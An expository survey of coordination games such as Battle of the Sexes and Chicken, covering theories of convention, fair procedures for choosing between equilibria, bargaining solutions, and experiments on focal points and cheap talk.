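Sugden models a dispute over property as Hawk-Dove, or Chicken. One equilibrium is the rule "insist if you already have the thing, and yield if you don't". With Aumann's payoffs, someone who expects the possessor to insist gets 2 by yielding and 0 by fighting. A possessor who expects the other to yield gets 7 by insisting and 6 by yielding, so both do better by following the rule. The opposite rule, under which the possessor yields and the other insists, is also an equilibrium. The practice is therefore self-sustaining and could have been otherwise,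 but it fails Lewis's test because the person who yields would rather the possessor yielded too.

Only some rules of priority can count as conventions under Lewis's definition. Sugden models priority rules with crossing games, in which two drivers approach a junction and one has to give way. If both drivers would be worse off when both stop than when only one does, because they lose time working out who should go, "give way to the right" is a coordination equilibrium. If the driver who gives way would lose less time when the other stops too, the game is Chicken and the same rule is not a coordination equilibrium. It seems strange that a few seconds' delay should determine whether the rule is a convention.

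Crawford (2022) gives more everyday cases, such as the rules for who gets a prime cinema seat, the shaded part of a footpath or the chemist's attention. Breaking these rules is not grounds for a lawsuit, and nobody designed them. Crawford quotes Sugden's conclusion that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it".

Sugden instead defines a convention by its stability. Once most people follow it, a few people who try something else do worse and cannot displace it. He applies this to reciprocity as well as property. For example, two academics who swap houses every summer may each keep the other's house tidy because if one leaves a mess this year, the other will leave one in return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this changes Lewis's definition only slightly, mostly by removing the fourth condition.

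Removing it does weaken one of Lewis's arguments. He thought that conventions tend to become norms because anyone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences as well as their own, and can expect to be reproached. This is true of the man who skips the ballet, but only half true of property. A person who fights for someone else's belongings hurts both of them, but an owner who gives way breaks the rule in a way that benefits the other person, who is unlikely to complain.

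### Following signals and taking turns

A couple who let a coin decide where they go are not playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because their choices are not independent. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf therefore proposed treating conventions as correlated equilibria, in which players can base their choices on a shared signal, such as a traffic light.

Vanderschraaf's first version adds a public intentions condition, which requires every player to want their intended action to be common knowledge. The couple with the coin satisfy it because, on tails, the man intends to go to the ballet and wants the woman to know this so that she will be there. Aumann's card scheme for Chicken does not satisfy it, because a player instructed to yield needs to keep this secret.

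Vanderschraaf's later version instead requires that each player have a decisive reason to conform if they expect the others to, that some players would have had a decisive reason to deviate if they had expected something else, and that both conditions be common knowledge. It does not require a coordination equilibrium, so it can include Sugden's rules of property.

In *Quasi-Conventions*, Skyrms (2023) considers a broader definition that includes schemes players would agree to follow before seeing the signal, even if they might regret it afterwards. He concludes that the strain of keeping such a commitment rules these schemes out as a definition of convention, although they can be parts of larger conventions. When each player has only two actions, the broader definition adds no new schemes. Always insisting differs from following the scheme only when the scheme says to yield, so a player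 who would gain by disobeying that suggestion would also gain by refusing the scheme at the outset.

Following a coin toss also meets Lewis's test if a strategy can specify what to do after each outcome. With payoffs of 3 and 2, each partner expects 2.5 from following it. If the man ignores the coin and always goes to the fight, he expects 1.5 and the woman expects 1, so both do worse. Swapping the meanings of heads and tails gives an equally good alternative.

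Turn-taking can be assessed in the same way, because Lewis allowed the recurring situation to be a series of connected decisions. Coleman gives Lewis's example of merchants setting prices. A merchant may gain in the short run at the others' expense, but the others soon respond, and over time the merchants either jointly keep prices adequate or go out of business.

Suppose the couple go to the fight one week and the ballet the next. Each gets 5 over the two weeks, and if either broke the pattern once, both would lose that evening's payoff. Alternation therefore meets Lewis's test. Starting with the ballet would also give each of them 5, so neither has a reason to care about the order if only the total matters. They still disagree about whether always going to the fight, which gives them 6 and 4, would be better than always going to the ballet.

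Chicken still fails the test when the drivers take turns insisting. With Aumann's payoffs, each driver gets 9 over two rounds. If one yields when it is their turn to insist, the other gets 13, so each driver does better when the other breaks the pattern.

Players who take turns also have to settle who goes first. Bhaskar (1997) uses "convention" for a rule that solves this problem. The players randomise until their actions assign them different roles, and the rule determines how they play from then on. When their interests conflict slightly, there is often a single best rule, and it is egalitarian. Dividing later rounds equally also makes early coordination more likely, because players have less to gain from winning the first round and so less reason to insist on it.

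### Why follow a precedent

Lewis thought people keep to a convention because precedent makes it salient, meaning it stands out from the alternatives. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that salience is not a reason to act. The man may notice that the ballet stands out because the couple went there last week, but this gives him no reason to go unless he can assume the woman will choose what stands out. She needs the same assumption about him. Coleman similarly objects that a precedent only matters to people who already expect each other to repeat what worked, and that this expectation is what Lewis is trying to explain.

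A reply can draw on Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden's *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), which reconstructs Lewis's theory of how people reason. The reconstruction concerns what people have reason to believe, whether or not they stop to think about it. One fact "indicates" another to a person if having reason to believe the first gives them reason to believe the second.

Suppose the couple have met at the ballet every week for a year. Both have reason to believe this, since both were there. These past meetings indicate to each that the other has reason to believe it too and, by induction, that both will be at the ballet next week. Each also has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence.

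The man can now reason that the woman remembers the past year, that it indicates to her what it indicates to him, and that she therefore has reason to expect them both at the ballet. The woman can reason likewise about him, and each conclusion supports a further one about what the other person has reason to expect. The man goes to the ballet because he has evidence that she will be there, so the precedent need not be a reason in itself. The reply also covers Coleman's drivers, who have reason to believe that others will keep right even if they never think about it.

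The reply only works if both partners see the same pattern in their past choices. If they went to the fight two weeks ago and the ballet last week, one might infer that they are alternating while the other infers that they have switched to the ballet for good. Sugden argues that every theory of learning from experience faces this problem, since any history fits many patterns. People need shared standards for deciding which patterns will continue, and he thinks salience is needed to explain those standards. Gilbert's objection therefore has some force even against the reconstruction, because the partners cannot work out by logic alone which pattern to continue.

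### Degrees of arbitrariness

Lewis's fifth condition requires an alternative but does not specify how likely it must have been. Gilbert pointed out that two equilibria can both meet Lewis's conditions even when one is far better for everyone. Lewis replied that a group could not form the necessary expectations around a very poor alternative. O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, prefers to call such conventions less arbitrary, and Gasparri (2024), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, reports a growing consensus that conventionality comes in degrees.

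O'Connor measures arbitrariness by how uncertain the outcome was before a convention emerged. If *P*ᵢ is the probability that outcome *i* emerges, the measure is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log₂ *P*ᵢ.

The measure is 0 when one outcome was certain and 1 when two were equally likely. One way to estimate the probabilities is to model a population whose members copy successful behaviour and find what share of its possible starting points leads to each outcome.

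Suppose everyone prefers the ballet, so that each person gets a payoff of 1 from meeting at the fight, *x* from meeting at the ballet, and 0 from a mismatch. The population settles on the fight only if more than *x*/(1 + *x*) of its members start there. The table lists this threshold for different values of *x*, including *x* = 100, the extreme case O'Connor uses to illustrate Gilbert's point.

| *x* | Starting points that lead to the fight | Arbitrariness |
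|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 |

"Always the ballet" is a convention at every value of *x*, but when *x* is 100, its higher payoff is most of the reason people follow it. "Always the fight" could also persist, but it would be fragile. O'Connor calculates that when *x* is 50, a switch by 3% of the population is enough to end it.

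O'Connor also applies the measure to a survey of 185 societies that recorded whether men or women did particular jobs. Making leather goods scores 0.99, because it was men's work about as often as women's. Spinning, which was mostly women's work, scores 0.52, and hunting large aquatic animals, which only men did, scores 0. These figures depend on which outcomes the researcher counts, and neighbouring societies may have copied each other.

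In Battle of the Sexes, the two pure equilibria are mirror images. If men and women form separate populations and every starting point is equally likely, each equilibrium emerges half the time and the measure is 1, the same as for choosing which side of the road to drive on. This is true whether the payoffs are 3 and 2 or 100 and 1, so the measure does not reflect how much the less favoured player loses under the convention.

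## Choosing an equilibrium as a problem of collective choice

The couple could look for a fair procedure to choose between the fight and the ballet. In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, they are two voters with opposite rankings of two options. Even in this simple case, no procedure is fair in every respect.

### Two voters, two options

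A voting rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when voters trade rankings. It is neutral if swapping the names of the options in every ranking also swaps them in the result. It is resolute if it always produces a single winner. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof that no rule for two voters and two options has all three properties.

Suppose the man ranks the fight first, the woman ranks the ballet first, and the rule selects the fight. If we exchange "fight" and "ballet" in both rankings, neutrality requires the rule to select the ballet. But the man and woman have now simply traded rankings, so anonymity requires the rule to still select the fight, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if the rule selects the ballet at the start.

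Adding a third voter removes the problem, because the majority then decides. In 1983, Hervé Moulin worked out which other elections have the same problem. As Xia reports the result, the three properties are incompatible exactly when the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, not counting 1 as a divisor. With two options, they are therefore incompatible whenever the number of voters is even.

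Two voters can have a rule with all three properties if there are three options, since 3 is not a sum of twos, but the rule will sometimes choose an option that both rank last. Suppose the couple add a film to the fight and the ballet. If both rank the film second, it is a natural compromise. If both rank it last, the fight and the ballet are still interchangeable, so the rule has to choose the film, the only option that favours neither partner.

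To avoid such results, a rule must never choose an option that everyone likes less than some other option. A rule can have this property as well as the other three exactly when the number of voters is not divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of options. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) states Moulin's result in this stricter form, which is never satisfied when there are two voters.

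### Favourites, coin tosses and turns

*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) quotes Moulin's practical advice to accept rules that allow ties and, if there has to be a single winner, to break ties by favouring a voter or an option. The couple could agree that the man decides whenever they disagree, or that they go to the ballet whenever they disagree.

If the couple's tastes never change, each rule gives one partner the better evening every time. If the man comes to prefer the ballet and the woman the fight, "the man decides" still favours him, but "the ballet if we disagree" now favours him instead of her. Across many couples, the first rule favours men and the second favours whichever partner prefers ballet.

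The exes have less choice because each of their two options gives a particular ex the better shop. Favouring an option therefore means favouring a person. They can avoid this only by tying the decision to something that varies, such as who woke up first that day.

The other options are to toss a coin, so that the rankings alone no longer determine the winner, and to take turns, so that the partners choose between sequences of events instead of between two events. The table compares the options over ten evenings with payoffs of 3 and 2. The last row shows the mixed equilibrium, in which the partners randomise separately.

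| Rule | Expected joint payoff | Man and woman expect | Man and woman end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man always decides | 50 | 30, 20 | 30, 20 |
| One coin toss for all ten evenings | 50 | 25, 25 | 30, 20 or 20, 30 |
| A coin toss every evening | 50 | 25, 25 | an average gap of 2.5 |
| Strict alternation | 50 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| Separate randomising | 24 | 12, 12 | varies |

Always favouring one partner is efficient, but it makes the partners unequal from the start. A single coin toss gives them equal expected payoffs but leaves them just as unequal once the coin has landed. Tossing a coin every evening reduces the expected gap, although their total payoffs end up exactly equal only about a quarter of the time. If the partners randomise separately, they are treated alike but lose more than half their joint payoff.

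The impossibility still applies to alternation, which looks like the best option. After an odd number of evenings, whoever had the first turn is ahead. If the couple might stop going out at any time, they again rank "fight first" and "ballet first" in opposite ways, and need a coin toss or a favourite to choose between them. But much less is at stake, because the first turn gives a lead of at most 1, compared with 10 for winning all ten evenings. Taking turns also doesn't help with a decision that people make only once, such as which of two cities to live in.

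Voting rules of this kind use only rankings, so their results don't depend on how strongly each partner cares. If one partner cares far more than the other, that might justify giving that partner more of the evenings. An arbitrator who knows how strong the preferences are can take this into account, but has to decide how to compare one person's gain with the other's.

### Braithwaite's two musicians

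The philosopher Richard Braithwaite addressed this problem in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1954. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) imagines two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, one a classical pianist and the other a jazz trumpeter. According to a summary in The Spectator (1955), they live in a house where anything louder than conversation carries between the flats, and both have the same free hour every day. Braithwaite asks how they should divide the playing time.

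The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the payoffs on a scale from 0 for each man's worst outcome to 1 for his best. Luke's payoff comes first.

| | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Luke silent** | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

As in the Battle of the Exes, the pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one insists and the other yields. But the neighbours' preferences are asymmetric. Luke's worst outcome is both of them playing, while Matthew prefers that to silence.

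Braithwaite first finds a common unit for the two men's payoffs. Each man has a prudent way of randomising that guarantees him a certain expected payoff whatever his neighbour does. Luke's is to play on 1/4 of evenings, which guarantees him 3/8, and Matthew's is to play on 1/5 of evenings, which guarantees him 1/5. Each can also randomise so that his neighbour can expect no more than the neighbour's own guarantee. Luke does this by playing on 9/10 of evenings, and Matthew by playing on 5/8.

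If Luke switches from the prudent frequency to the other one while Matthew remains prudent, Luke's expected payoff rises by about 0.368. If Matthew switches while Luke remains prudent, Matthew's rises by about 0.307. Braithwaite assumes that these gains are equally large, which amounts to multiplying Luke's payoffs by 5 and Matthew's by 6 before comparing them.

The second step is to find what each man would get if each tried only to get ahead of the other. In the new units, each does better in this contest by playing, whatever the other does, so both play. Luke then gets 0 and Matthew gets 6 × 1/9 = 2/3.

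Finally, the arbitrator preserves Matthew's lead of 2/3 and makes both men as well off as possible by having them play on different evenings. If Luke plays on a share *w* of evenings, his average payoff is (1 + *w*)/2 and Matthew's is 1 − 7*w*/9. The condition is

5(1 + *w*)/2 + 2/3 = 6(1 − 7*w*/9), so *w* = 17/43.

Luke gets 17 of every 43 evenings and Matthew gets 26. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf, 2018) prints the division as 16 to 27, but applying Braithwaite's method to the payoffs gives 17 to 26.

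### The trouble with threats

Matthew gets more evenings largely because a breakdown would hurt him less. If he instead disliked the noise more than silence, so that he got 0 if both played and 1/9 if neither did, the same method would give Luke 21 evenings and Matthew 22. Yet under either schedule exactly one of them plays each evening, so neither the silence nor the noise that Matthew is comparing ever occurs.

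John Rawls thought that such advantages have no place in a theory of justice. In a passage quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), he argues that a fair agreement between free and equal people has to exclude the bargaining advantages that build up in a society over time, including threat advantage. A defender of Braithwaite could reply that Luke has to live next to Matthew as he is, and that Matthew has no reason to accept a schedule that ignores what he could do without one. This makes the schedule a good prediction of what two hard bargainers would settle for, but not necessarily a fair division.

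The common unit is also questionable. Braithwaite supports it with an argument about the geometry of a parabola, which seems unlikely to persuade a neighbour who wanted more evenings. If the arbitrator instead compares payoffs on the original 0-to-1 scale, the same procedure gives Luke only 7 evenings in 23.

### Other bargaining solutions

John Nash's bargaining solution avoids the need to compare the two men's payoffs. It starts from what each gets if they fail to agree and chooses the division that maximises the product of their gains over that point. If disagreement means that both play, the product is

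(1 + *w*)/2 × (8 − 7*w*)/9,

which is highest when *w* = 1/14. Luke gets one evening in 14. Multiplying all of his payoffs by ten would multiply the product by ten for every division and leave the best one unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes Matthew's larger share to his stronger position if they disagree. This explains most of the gap in Braithwaite's division, but not in Nash's. Even if the noise of both playing at once were worth 0 to Matthew, Nash's solution would give Luke only one evening in seven. The main reason is that Luke gets half of his best payoff when Matthew plays, while Matthew gets only 2/9 of his when Luke plays. Moving an evening from Luke to Matthew therefore gains Matthew 7/9 of his best payoff and loses Luke only half of his.

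The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a third solution, which compares each person's gain with the most that person could hope to gain. Here it gives both men the same fraction of that maximum. The table shows the results for the musicians and the property that each type of solution lacks, according to the encyclopedia.

| Solution | Luke's share of evenings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 1/14, or 7% | A person can lose when new outcomes that favour them become available |
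| Equal gains on the 0–1 scale | 7/23, or 30% | The result depends on the units of payoff |
| Gauthier: equal fractions of the greatest gain | 4/11, or 36% | Subgroups may have reason to renegotiate their shares |
| Equal gains in Braithwaite's units | 17/43, or 40% | The result depends on the units of payoff |

For the couple with payoffs of 3 and 2, all of these methods give an equal split because the partners' positions are symmetric. The methods diverge when one partner cares more. If the woman values the ballet with company at 4 instead of 3, the couple always goes to the ballet under Nash's solution, because the product of their payoffs is higher there, which also makes the ballet risk-dominant. Under Gauthier's solution, they go to the ballet on 60% of evenings. If their gains are equalized in the stated units, they go on only a third of evenings, because the woman gains more from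 each one and so needs fewer to match the man's total. Her stronger preference therefore increases her share of evenings under Nash's solution but reduces it under equal gains.

Nash avoided comparing one person's gains with another's, but people seem to want to make that comparison. Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested his assumptions on thirty pairs of people. The bargains fitted his assumptions that people in identical positions get identical results and that removing options nobody would have chosen makes no difference. But they constantly violated his assumption that the units used to measure each person's gains don't matter, perhaps because the subjects compared their gains whenever they could.

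Vanderschraaf reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which agents learn from repeated bargaining. His agents could settle on many divisions of the same good. He argues that two of these, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff, would stand out to them, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two conflict.

### Rights over one's own choices

Another approach is to let people decide matters that concern only themselves. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even a minimal right of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. In 1974 Allan Gibbard found that such rights can also conflict with each other, using an example in which one person wants to make the same choice as the other, who wants to choose differently.

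Suppose two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. The conformist wants their shirts to match and the nonconformist wants them to differ. Each has a right over their own shirt, so if two outcomes differ only in the colour of one person's shirt, that person's preference settles which is better. If both wear white, the nonconformist has the right to change to blue. The conformist then has the right to change to blue too. The nonconformist can then go back to white, and the conformist can follow. Each of the four outcomes therefore violates somebody's right.

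The shirt example has no pure equilibrium, so giving each person the right to choose their own shirt leaves no acceptable outcome. For the couple, giving each partner the right to decide where they personally spend the evening rules out the mismatches but leaves both pure equilibria, the fight and the ballet, so the right alone does not determine which one to choose.

Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's response to Sen as a revised system of rights that is consistent with the Pareto principle. In this system, people can give up a right when using it would leave them worse off. Breyer and Gardner (1980), in *Liberal paradox, game equilibrium, and Gibbard optimum*, describe Gibbard's solution as the equilibrium of a game and find that allowing voluntary cooperation is not enough to remove Sen's conflict.

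Other theorists changed the definition of a right. The economist Suzumura traces this approach to an observation Robert Nozick made in 1974, which Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others developed using game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination, but leaves out preferences. On this view, a right to choose a shirt is the freedom to put on either one. The conformist has no claim to a matching outfit, so no combination of shirts the two wear violates anyone's right.

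This removes the contradiction but doesn't help the couple choose, because giving each partner the freedom to go to either event recreates the game they started with. A right would decide where they go only if it covered the joint decision, such as a right to choose where both of them go on Fridays, and the couple would then have to agree on who gets it.

### Fairness over a series of decisions

Groups often face the same disagreement repeatedly, and more recent work takes this into account. In perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, the rule gives more weight to voters who lost earlier decisions.

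Suppose three friends go out every week, and two of them always want the fight while the third always wants the ballet. Under majority rule, the third friend never gets to choose. Suppose instead that each person's vote starts with a weight of 1, gains 1 after each loss, and returns to 1 after a win, with ties going to the larger group. The fight wins 2 to 1 in the first week. In the second week the vote is tied at 2 to 2, so the fight wins again. In the third week the ballet wins 3 to 2. The same pattern of wins then repeats, so the third friend, who makes up a third of the group, chooses one week in three.

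With only two voters, the first week's vote is a tie between equals, and the impossibility applies again. A coin toss settles that week. The loser's vote then counts for more the next week, and the couple alternate from then on.

Researchers in temporal fair division apply the same concern to goods people receive over time. They study whether the division is fair along the way as well as in total. Suppose the couple go to the fight for five weeks and then to the ballet for five. Each ends with 25, just as if they had alternated, but after five weeks the man has 15 and the woman 10. If they separate then, she never gets her turns at the ballet. Under alternation, neither is ever more than 1 ahead.

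Alternation is the two-person form of a round-robin picking sequence, in which people choose one item each in a fixed, repeating order. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) use this sequence as their standard of perfect turn-taking in a game where several players compete for one prize per round. They show that nobody has reason to envy anyone else at the end of each cycle. Within a cycle, though, people late in the order are still waiting for their turn. The couple can share this disadvantage by reversing the order every other time (fight, ballet, ballet, fight), so that each partner is ahead after one of every four evenings.

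Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that work on perpetual voting, temporal fair division and picking sequences assumes a planner who can enforce the result. They study whether learning agents come to take turns without one. The couple would need little enforcement on any particular evening, since neither partner gains that evening by breaking the turn-taking pattern.

The planner matters more if one partner tries to change the schedule. If the man boycotts one ballet evening, he loses 2. If the woman then gives in and goes to the fight every week, he gains 1 on each evening that would have been hers, so he has a net gain after three of those evenings. The woman can use the same tactic, and if both do, they both lose every evening until one gives up.

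## How strangers coordinate in a single meeting

A couple can take turns over the years, but two strangers who meet once have to settle immediately who gives way. If they have nothing to guide them, the mixed equilibrium is the natural benchmark for how well they should do. With payoffs of 3 and 2, they coordinate 48% of the time in that equilibrium.

Experimenters have tried several ways of beating that rate. In their experiments, people usually play the same game many times for money, with a new anonymous partner each time, according to Vincent Crawford's *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998). This lets players get used to the game without building up a history with anyone.

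### Options that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate without talking if one option, called a focal point, stands out to all of them. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Their most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked as well if both had gone there.

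Schelling also asked people to imagine splitting $100. Two players each write down a claim, and they get what they claimed if the total is no more than $100 and nothing otherwise. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. Any two claims that add up to $100 are an equilibrium, but each player would like the larger one. An even split stands out partly because it favours neither player. Battle of the Sexes has no even split, so a focal point can only help if it leads one player to accept an outcome they like less.

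In 2008, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested whether an obvious choice helps strangers coordinate. In an unpaid version, they asked people to imagine being matched with a University of Chicago student. Each player chose between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. In the paid versions, the options were X and Y, and X was the more obvious choice. When the payoffs were unequal, player 2 did better if both chose the obvious option, and player 1 did better if both chose the other one.

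The table uses the choices that Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010) report in *Strategic Thinking*. Expected coordination is the chance that a randomly chosen player 1 and a randomly chosen player 2 pick the same option.

| Options | Payoffs for matching | Player 1s choosing the obvious option | Player 2s choosing the obvious option | Expected coordination | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
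| Sears or AT&T | 100 each | 90% | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| Sears or AT&T | 101 and 100 | 61% | 58% | 52% | 50% |
| Sears or AT&T | 110 and 100 | 50% | 47% | 50% | 50% |
| X or Y | 5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| X or Y | 5.1 and 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| X or Y | 6 and 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| X or Y | 10 and 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% | 44% |

A 2% difference in payoffs was enough to make players coordinate on X or Y less often than if each had tossed a coin. At that rate, each player could expect a payoff of about 1.9, whereas choosing X together would have given them 5 and 5.1.

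Pairs failed to coordinate for a different reason as the gap between the payoffs grew. With payoffs of 5.1 and 5, most people in both roles chose their partner's favourite, and both yielded in 56% of possible pairings. With payoffs of 6 and 5, most people chose their own favourite, and both insisted in 41%.

### Why a small difference does so much damage

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain this reversal with a level-k model, in which people imagine how someone would choose on instinct and then think one or two steps beyond that. Suppose an instinctive player chooses their own favourite with a probability *p* slightly above 1/2. If player 1 thinks one step ahead, they expect player 2 to choose X, player 2's favourite, with probability *p*. With payoffs of 5.1 and 5, choosing X earns player 1 5*p* on average and choosing Y earns 5.1(1 − *p*), so X is better if *p* is above 0.505. With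 payoffs of 6 and 5, X is better only if *p* is above 0.545.

If *p* is 0.52, for example, one-step thinkers yield when the difference is tiny and insist when it is larger. Two-step thinkers expect this and do the opposite. If 70% of people think one step ahead and 30% think two, a pair coordinates when it contains one of each, which happens 42% of the time. The observed coordination rates for the three unequal X and Y games were 38%, 46% and 47%.

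The model fits well, but only if *p* lies in a narrow range. It also predicts that everyone will choose X when payoffs are equal, but only 76% did. The reversal also didn't appear in the Sears Tower games, where players stopped favoring the obvious label as the payoffs moved apart.

According to a competing theory, team reasoning, people look for the rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. With payoffs of 5.1 and 5, that rule is "choose X", since matching matters far more than who gets the extra 0.1. Team reasoners should therefore have ignored the difference, but most players didn't. Nicholas Bardsley and his co-authors compared the theories in 2010 by giving people the same set of labels in three tasks. Participants picked a label in one task, guessed what a picker had chosen in another, and tried to match a partner in the third. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium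 Strategic Thinking*, a later version of the 2010 survey, describes the results as giving some support to each theory. It also questions whether picking a label reveals what people take to be instinctive in a game, because someone may pick a label they like without thinking it stands out.

*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that larger payoffs increased coordination on the obvious label when both players got the same amount, but made no difference when they got different amounts. With unequal payoffs, coordination stayed close to the rates predicted by both the mixed equilibrium and the level-k model. This suggests that people reason differently once payoffs are unequal, though it can't show which of the two predictions is right. Stefan Penczynski and his co-authors tried splitting the payoffs to draw attention to what the players had in common. Coordination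 improved when the common part was very prominent, but the players' conflicting interests still hindered it.

### Gender as a cue

Both players get the same information from a label such as X, but they can use a cue that distinguishes them to settle who insists and who yields, which is also what the exes need. In 1997 the economist Håkan Holm developed the idea of labelling people's partners in these experiments. Gender is an obvious label to try in a game called Battle of the Sexes.

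*Gender Differences in Experimental Discrimination*, which builds on Holm's design, argues that stereotypes about men and women correspond naturally to the strategies in Battle of the Sexes, and that players use them when trying to coordinate. If both players expect men to insist and women to yield, a man and a woman can coordinate without communicating. Neither gains by being the only one to act against the stereotype, even if both think it is false. With payoffs of 3 and 2, the woman gets 2 if she yields and nothing if she insists, so the expectation can sustain itself even though women get the smaller payoff in every such encounter. The stereotype doesn't help two men or two women coordinate.

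The argument assumes only that people believe others will act on the stereotype, so it holds even if no one dislikes women or believes that men deserve more.

### What makes a message credible

Most couples would coordinate by talking. Economists call talk "cheap" if it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such talk can still help people coordinate, and can work better than a focal point. In their example, two friends who want to eat together can choose among three good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station, where people in that town go if they have forgotten to arrange a place. Meeting there is worth 1 to each friend, but if one of them can tell the other "I'm off to Eatery 2", they each get 3.

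Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether a listener should believe what a speaker says he will do. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Battle of the Sexes, the man's message "I'm going to the fight" passes both tests. If the woman believes him, she goes to the fight, and he wants to be there with her. If he were going to the ballet, he would want her there, so he would not tell her he was going to the fight.

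In Chicken, "I'm not going to swerve" passes only the first test, because even a driver who plans to swerve wants the other to believe it. The threat is therefore less believable than a similar announcement from one member of the couple in Battle of the Sexes.

If only one person speaks, the message only has to be credible for the two to coordinate. But if the man says he is going to the fight while the woman says she is going to the ballet, each message is credible on its own, yet together they don't settle where the two will meet. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians trying to pass each other who keep stepping the same way.

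### Farrell's model of two speakers

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, worked out how much talk helps when both players speak at once. He modeled two firms considering entry into a market with room for only one, where the payoffs resemble those of Battle of the Sexes. In each round of talk, both players announce what they intend to do. If the announcements fit together, the players treat them as an agreement and keep it. If they don't, the players ignore them and try again. If the rounds run out without an agreement, they play the mixed equilibrium.

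Farrell assumes that the players have no way to tell their roles apart, so both announce that they will insist with the same probability *s*. Let *v* be what each can expect if this round fails. Announcing "insist" leads to *v* if the other also insists and to *a* if the other yields. Announcing "yield" leads to *b* if the other insists and to *v* if the other yields as well. Each is willing to randomise when these are equally good:

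*sv* + (1 − *s*)*a* = *sb* + (1 − *s*)*v*, so *s* = (*a* − *v*)/(*a* + *b* − 2*v*).

With payoffs of 3 and 2 and a single round, *v* is 1.2, the expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium, and each player announces "insist" 69% of the time. The players reach an agreement 43% of the time and coordinate by luck in 48% of the remaining cases, so they coordinate 70% of the time overall. Repeating the calculation for more rounds gives the table below.

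| *a* | *b* | No talk | One round | Three rounds | Unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 48% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 37.5% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 17% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

As rounds of talk are added, the chance of coordinating approaches 2*b*/(*a* + *b*), which is below 100% whenever the players disagree. Extra rounds lose their value because players insist more when they will have other chances to settle. With three rounds to go and payoffs of 3 and 2, each player opens by insisting 96% of the time. In the limit, each expects exactly *b*, the same as they would get by letting the other choose at the start. Matthew Rabin later showed that in a much wider class of games, players can expect at least this much with enough rounds of talk.

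The players could do better by using their messages as a coin toss. For example, each could say "odd" or "even", and both could go to the fight if the words match and to the ballet if they don't. Neither player could steer the result if the other chose a word at random. Farrell and Rabin think each player is more likely to argue for their own favourite, which seems right for people who have not already agreed to such a scheme. They add that a rigid social convention may serve the players better than talk if it is unclear who controls the conversation.

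### One speaker does better than two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared play without messages to play with one speaker, and with two speakers who had either one round or three. Each message stated which action the player planned to take. Crawford's survey gives the coordination rates from these experiments and two follow-ups by the same team:

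| Who speaks | Coordination |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| Both, one round | 55% |
| Both, three rounds | 63% |
| One player | 95% |

When only one player spoke, the pair almost always coordinated on that player's preferred outcome. When both spoke, more rounds of communication helped, but more than a third of pairs still failed to coordinate. Crawford considers these results very close to the predictions of Farrell's analysis.

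Farrell and Rabin are more cautious about the two-speaker results. They note that many players announced plans that were neither self-signalling nor self-committing, apparently hoping for an attractive outcome that was not an equilibrium. The plain Battle of the Sexes has no such outcome, so two speakers might do better there.

Letting both players send messages helps when they want the same thing, but gets in the way when each is trying to claim a prize. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, so each may play safe and catch rabbits. The players already agree on the best outcome and only need reassurance. In the same team's experiments, two-way messages raised coordination on the better equilibrium from almost zero to 90%, while one-way messages raised it to only 53%.

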